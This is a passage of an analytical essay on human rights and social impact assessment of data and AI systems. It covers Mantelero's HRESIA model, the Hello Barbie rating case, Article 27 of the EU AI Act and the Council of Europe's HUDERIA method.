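Some harms appear only when a system is in use. Mantelero therefore borrows the idea of vigilance from the regulation of medicines, so that controllers and authorities can react quickly to unexpected and dangerous results. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. In a footnote, he mentions a proposed duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control.

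Tay is a rather easy case because its failure was public and obvious. Unlike a patient with a side effect, who usually knows she is ill, a night-shift driver may not know that her premium is unusual, so waiting for complaints would not reveal the harm to her group. The insurer would have to compare outcomes across occupations or incomes, which would again require data it might not otherwise hold. Mantelero gives vigilance only a few lines and does not specify what companies should measure, whom they should tell, or when an authority may order them to stop.

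### The objection from prediction power

A more radical criticism is that even this broader assessment misses the source of the danger. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *New paper*, reject the individualistic approach to data protection and propose protecting "predictive privacy" instead. They argue that the danger begins when a company trains a model, before it has predicted anything about anyone. If enough users of a platform state that they smoke, the platform can learn to estimate which other users smoke from their online behaviour. It may train the model on anonymised data, which generally fall outside the GDPR, and a single user who deletes her record will hardly affect the result.

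Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this capacity "prediction power" and argue that a legal regime built on individual fundamental rights cannot capture it. They think group privacy doesn't capture it either, because a company can use many people's data to expose a single person without treating the members of any group alike.

Mantelero agrees with part of this. He says the law frames human rights mostly as individual rights, which is why he adds social and ethical values, and his assessment does not wait for an individual to bring a claim. He also warns against moving a model from one setting to another. He cites PredPol, an algorithm that, according to his source, was designed to predict earthquakes and later used by police to identify crime hotspots. But his assessors examine particular applications. They could approve each one while the company accumulates an ability to predict almost anything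 about almost anyone, and nobody in his procedure is responsible for asking whether it should have that ability. The report does not answer this part of the objection. A new collective right would not fully answer it either, since collective interests are hard to enforce, as environmental law shows.

### What the committee adopted

The 2019 guidelines keep the broad outlook. Under the general guidance, anyone assessing an AI application should consider human rights, "the functioning of democracies" and social and ethical values. Developers, manufacturers and service providers should take a precautionary approach and act to prevent and mitigate risks. They should also avoid bias at every stage, including hidden and unintentional bias. The committee also warns about reusing models in a different context.

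The committee specifically tells developers to assess only effects on human rights and fundamental freedoms. Considering effects on democracy and social values remains a general principle that no clause makes a specific duty. The text omits the three layers of values. It mentions groups twice, in the clauses on participatory assessment and public debate, but does not explain how to find a group whose members do not know that they belong to it.

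The committee encourages the use of expert committees but does not require it, as with participatory assessment. It also wants data protection authorities to cooperate with the authorities responsible for consumer protection, competition and anti-discrimination. This could help in cases like that of the night-shift drivers, where a consumer or equality body might be better placed to act than a data protection authority.

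The firmest clause concerns public procurement. Mantelero had suggested that public bodies "may" require transparency and prior assessment from their suppliers, and that contracts could set aside some trade secrecy so that auditors can examine the system. The committee wrote "should" instead and added vigilance to the suppliers' duties. Although the text is non-binding, a city can write these duties into a contract and enforce them. The clause doesn't help customers of a private car insurer, who buy their policies individually and are in no position to demand an assessment.

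## The HRESIA model and the assessments that followed

Mantelero proposed his own form of prior assessment, the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA), in an article he wrote in the spring of 2018, shortly before the first draft of his report for the committee. The report cites the article and uses the same three layers of values. Its proposals on expert committees and participation also follow the article closely.

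Mantelero writes in *Beyond Data* (2022) that an EU research project launched in 2017 produced a forerunner of HRESIA called PESIA, in which the "P" stood for privacy. PESIA's legal part dealt mostly with data protection. When he presented it at a UN workshop in Geneva in February 2018, Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, encouraged him to consider human rights more broadly.

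### How the model works

A company begins with a questionnaire that helps it identify the rights and values at stake. If the case is easy, the company can assess and reduce the risks on its own. In a harder case, an ad hoc committee of experts applies the rights and values to the particular product and weighs conflicting interests. Either step may lead the company to consult the people affected. The company starts this process at the design stage and repeats it as the product changes.

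Suppose a school wants software that predicts which pupils will drop out. The questionnaire would direct the school to the rights to privacy, education and non-discrimination. A committee might then ask whether teachers will give up on pupils with high scores, and advise the school to use the scores only to offer extra help. If the school later wanted to use them to allocate places in advanced classes, it would have to repeat the assessment.

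The committee's opinions do not bind the company, but Mantelero notes that the company may cite them when defending its decisions. He wants committees to document their deliberations and keep the records. To share the cost, a group of companies could set up a permanent committee, or one committee could serve all the small businesses in an area.

### Comparison with other assessments

Mantelero places HRESIA between the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which he finds too narrow, and social and ethical assessments, which he finds too broad. HRESIA is a scaled-down version of the human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which companies already used for projects such as mines.

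| Assessment | Scope | Benchmark | Who carries it out | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | One processing operation, or several similar ones | In practice, mainly data quality and security | The controller, with possible review by the supervisory authority | Mostly internal work |
| HRIA | Most of a company's activities in one or more countries | Internationally recognised human rights | Outside assessors | Often several months of interviews and data collection |
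| Social impact assessment | Large projects and their effects on how people live | Issues that assessors and communities choose for each project | Assessors, with the communities affected | High |
| Ethical impact assessment | A specific process or a whole branch of technology | Broad ethical principles | Often an ethics committee | Hard to repeat across a company's many projects |
| HRESIA | One use of data | Human rights, interpreted in light of social and ethical values | The controller, with a committee for hard cases | More than a DPIA, less than an HRIA |

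Mantelero criticizes how DPIAs are done in practice more than the law itself. The GDPR already refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", but the early templates from supervisory authorities concentrated on data quality and security. One could reply that the authorities just need to write better templates. Mantelero partly agrees, since he presents HRESIA as a way for the DPIA to evolve.

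He also distinguishes assessments based on rights from those that weigh risks against benefits. A company cannot make up for violating one person's rights by benefiting someone else, the way it can offset its carbon emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. The distinction is not absolute, because rights conflict with one another and the HRESIA committee has to balance them.

The HRESIA takes less time than an HRIA mainly because it replaces field research with the questionnaire and the committee's expertise. The HRIA of the Bisha mine in Eritrea began in July 2013 and produced its final report in February 2014, which is far too slow for a company that launches dozens of data projects a year. But experts who have not done the interviews may know little about the people affected, so the HRESIA depends more heavily on good consultation. Mantelero allows companies to skip consultation where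 a single use of data has a limited impact, but a company may not be able to judge the impact without consulting anyone.

### Why the assessment became voluntary

Mantelero originally wanted a compulsory assessment. Between 2014 and 2017 he presented the idea in Lisbon, Amsterdam and Berlin, where several commentators, some from industry, worried about the resources it would take. The discussions on the Big Data guidelines showed similar difficulties with making an ethical and social assessment mandatory. In the HRESIA article he therefore recommends a voluntary assessment, which he thinks businesses will find more acceptable. It also fits better with the GDPR.

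Mantelero expects companies to adopt HRESIA where their customers care about the ethics of data use, as with health care or products for children, and suggests that it may give them a competitive advantage. This is plausible when the customer is also the person affected, but much less so for predictive policing and credit scoring, which are among his main examples. In predictive policing, the police force buys the software, and the residents of the district it patrols cannot switch to another provider.

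A voluntary assessment is likely to miss many of the cases that worried Mantelero. But nobody had tried the method in 2018, and a legal duty to use it might have produced a lot of paperwork and little else. Making it voluntary seems reasonable at first, but not as a permanent arrangement.

### The paternalism objection

Mantelero defends a slightly paternalistic assessment by arguing that people often lack the knowledge or freedom to decide for themselves. This justifies protecting people in that position, but not someone who understands the risk and wants to take it, such as a patient with a rare disease who is eager to share her genome with an experimental research service. The committee would need to ask whether it is protecting people from a choice they cannot properly make or overriding one they can, but Mantelero does not build this question into the model.

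His other reply, that companies may ignore the findings, would no longer be available if legislators made companies act on them.

A better reply to the charge of paternalism follows from Mantelero's own account of the collective dimension. A patient's genome also reveals information about the patient's relatives. If the committee advises against the service for their sake, it is not being paternalistic, because it is protecting people who never made the choice. The objection is therefore strongest where a use of data affects only those who agree to it, and Mantelero was mainly concerned with uses that also affect others.

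### A method for rating effects on human rights

The 2018 article was a blueprint with no questionnaire or test, and Mantelero said the questions still needed careful drafting and validation. In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (2021), Mantelero and Esposito supplied much of what was missing on the human rights side. They drew on more than 700 decisions and documents from the data protection authorities of six countries, and found that human rights already underpinned the authorities' decisions on data use.

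Assessors begin with a list of questions about the product, the countries where the company will sell it, the rights it may affect, and the groups to consult. They then rate each right on four variables, using a scale from 1 to 4.

| Variable | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | 4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Improbable | May occur | High probability | Highly likely |
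| Exposure: share of the identified population at risk | Few or very few | Some | The majority | Almost all |
| Gravity of the harm | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious or even irreversible |
| Effort needed to overcome it | No problem | A few difficulties | Serious difficulties | May be impossible to overcome |

Assessors combine probability and exposure to rate likelihood, and gravity and effort to rate severity. They then combine likelihood and severity to rate the overall impact. Each result comes from a combination table, and assessors may adapt the likelihood table to the system and to feedback from experts and stakeholders. A graph of the overall ratings shows which right needs attention first. The designers then change the product, and the assessors rate it again. The assessors also record any legal factor that excludes a risk, such as a feature that the law requires.

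### The case of the talking doll

Mantelero and Esposito tried the method on Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel had already stopped selling. A child pressed the belt buckle and spoke, and software in the cloud chose a reply from more than 8,000 prepared lines. The company stored the recordings, and parents could listen to, share or delete them.

The ratings below start from the basic idea of such a doll.

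| Right | Stage | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Before | High | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | **High** |
| | After | Low | Low | Low or medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
| Freedom of thought | Before | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | **Medium** |
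| | After | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | **Low** |
| Psychological and physical safety | Before | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
| | After | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |

Privacy scores worst because all the users are children and the company records their conversations, which may include sensitive information. Mantelero and Esposito propose keeping the AI functions off until a parent activates them, avoiding questions that invite personal disclosures, encrypting the data, and not using conversations for marketing. They rate the likelihood of harm after these changes as low in the text but medium in the summary table. The final rating is medium either way, because low likelihood and medium severity also combine to medium, as the safety ratings show.

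Freedom of thought is at stake because the doll can pass on values that parents have not chosen. One of its lines was "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". The proposed remedies include a more diverse writing team, maps of the content so that parents don't have to read all 8,000 lines, and options to change the content. Mantelero and Esposito say the risk would be much higher if AI generated the dialogue from web searches instead of selecting prepared lines. A toy built on a current language model would therefore need a new assessment.

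The safety ratings reflect the danger that a hacker could speak to the child through the doll. Better authentication and encryption reduce the probability from medium to low, but the overall rating stays the same because the scale is too coarse to show the improvement. The scale also does not determine whether a doll with a "medium" risk to children's safety is fit for sale, which remains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

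### What the ratings can and cannot measure

Mantelero and Esposito accept that the method cannot measure impacts precisely. The ratings are expert judgements, expressed as ranges. The numbers rank the levels, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. They also warn that averaging across rights treats all rights as equally important, although their results for the doll include an overall figure, which falls from medium/high to medium/low.

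A less obvious difficulty is that exposure depends on which population the assessor identifies. Suppose the insurer that charges more for driving at night has 50,000 customers, 1,000 of them drive late at night, and 900 of those are shift workers. The surcharge harms the shift workers, who are under 2 per cent of all customers, which makes exposure low, but 90 per cent of late-night drivers, which makes it high or very high. The method gives no reason to prefer either population, and a company would be tempted to choose the larger one. Exposure also measures the share of people harmed, not the number, so a harm to most users of an app gets the same score whether the app has a thousand users or a hundred million.

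The doll case is weak evidence that the method works. Mantelero and Esposito say that the doll's history confirms their result, since it was withdrawn mainly because of privacy and hacking. But they knew this when they assigned the ratings. They also consulted no parents, and instead inferred from published reactions what parents would have said. A better test would have two teams rate a new product separately, to see whether they agree and whether their ratings predict later complaints.

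Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, warn more generally that unclear scope, methods and best practices could undermine impact assessments for AI, though they think such assessments are promising. Mantelero and Esposito explain the steps fairly clearly, but they are less clear about how an assessor should choose between two defensible ratings. A company's interests could most easily influence the result at that point.

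The method seems most useful for comparing versions of one product, as with the prepared and generated dialogue. The same people judge both versions, so many of their biases will cancel out, and they have to write down reasons that others can dispute. Comparing a doll with a credit score on the same scale would be much less reliable.

For large projects, Mantelero and Esposito propose independent assessment instead of self-assessment. They discuss Sidewalk Toronto, an abandoned plan by a subsidiary of Google's parent company to redevelop part of the city's waterfront with data-driven services, but do not rate it because a full assessment would need extensive fieldwork. They argue that assessors should examine the project as a whole, since many systems under one dominant company can have effects that separate assessments would not reveal. This partly answers the objection from prediction power,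 but only for systems in the same project.

The social and ethical side of HRESIA has no comparable scale. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero makes the rights method central to the model but leaves social and ethical questions to experts, who should work with the people affected. He thinks standard questionnaires cannot capture what is specific to each case. He is probably right, but this makes the part of HRESIA that went furthest beyond existing law the hardest for outsiders to check.

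### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. The duty also covers organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

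The organisation has to describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, and what specific harms they may suffer. It must also plan for human oversight, complaints and its response if those harms occur. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the FRIA complements it.

The Act originally set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for these listed uses.

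The FRIA does not depend on companies volunteering, but it is narrower than HRESIA. It covers fundamental rights but not a community's social and ethical values. Article 27 does not require an expert committee or consultation with the groups affected. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, usually after the developer has made the main design choices. The FRIA would not help the night-shift drivers, because Article 27 does not cover private car insurers.

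Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the Commission's proposal had neglected fundamental rights in its treatment of risk, and that the European Parliament obtained the duty to conduct a FRIA during negotiations. He traces the FRIA to international experience with human rights impact assessments, which is older than HRESIA, so the similarity between the FRIA and HRESIA is not evidence that legislators took the idea from him.

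Mantelero's influence on how organisations carry out the fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) required by Article 27 of the AI Act is easier to document. He calls the design of assessment models "the elephant in the room" of the Act, and outlines the main elements of a template that organisations could also use outside Article 27. He wants the template to follow established risk-management methods so that organisations can combine it with the other checks the Act requires. In January 2025 the Catalan data protection authority published a FRIA method it had developed with him, together with worked cases. The cases show that organisations can complete the procedure, but not that it prevents harm.

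### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has its own method, HUDERIA, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the general methodology in November 2024. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds the first practical resources, which the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2026. Public bodies and companies can use the method, but it is not binding, even on states that join the Council's separate treaty on AI.

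HUDERIA has four elements. Assessors analyse the system's context and decide how much further work the risks justify, consult stakeholders, assess the risks and impacts in more detail, and draw up a plan to reduce or remedy them. They should also review the results as the system or its surroundings change. The context analysis includes an early judgement on whether an AI system is an appropriate solution at all, a question Mantelero had also wanted public authorities to ask.

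HUDERIA's variables (scale, scope, reversibility and probability) closely resemble Mantelero and Esposito's (gravity, exposure, effort and probability). But the Council of Europe describes its variables as well known and refers to the UN's principles on business and human rights, so a common source could explain the resemblance.

HUDERIA includes the number of people affected in severity, while Mantelero and Esposito include the share affected in likelihood, and this difference affects the results. Suppose a fault in a benefits system is improbable but would stop payments to everyone in the country. The number of people affected would make the harm more severe under HUDERIA but more "likely" under the other method, which is a confusing way to describe an improbable event. HUDERIA also includes how vulnerable the people are and how long the harm lasts. Its treatment of scope seems better suited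 to the collective effects that concerned Mantelero in 2018.

The documented history suggests that HRESIA and HUDERIA are linked more by shared institutions than by direct borrowing. HUDERIA began in the Council's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021. The committee asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to prepare the original proposal. Mantelero took part in the committee's work and compared its plans with HRESIA in his 2022 book. He may well have influenced the discussion, but his participation does not prove that the Institute used his model.

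Before the Council adopted the method, two research and advocacy organisations, ECNL and Data & Society, welcomed the plan but warned that the Council still had significant work to do to develop, test and implement it. Some of that work was unfinished in the 2026 edition, which contains detailed resources for analysing context, including lists of risk factors and sensitive sectors, but not yet the guidance on who is responsible for what during a system's life.
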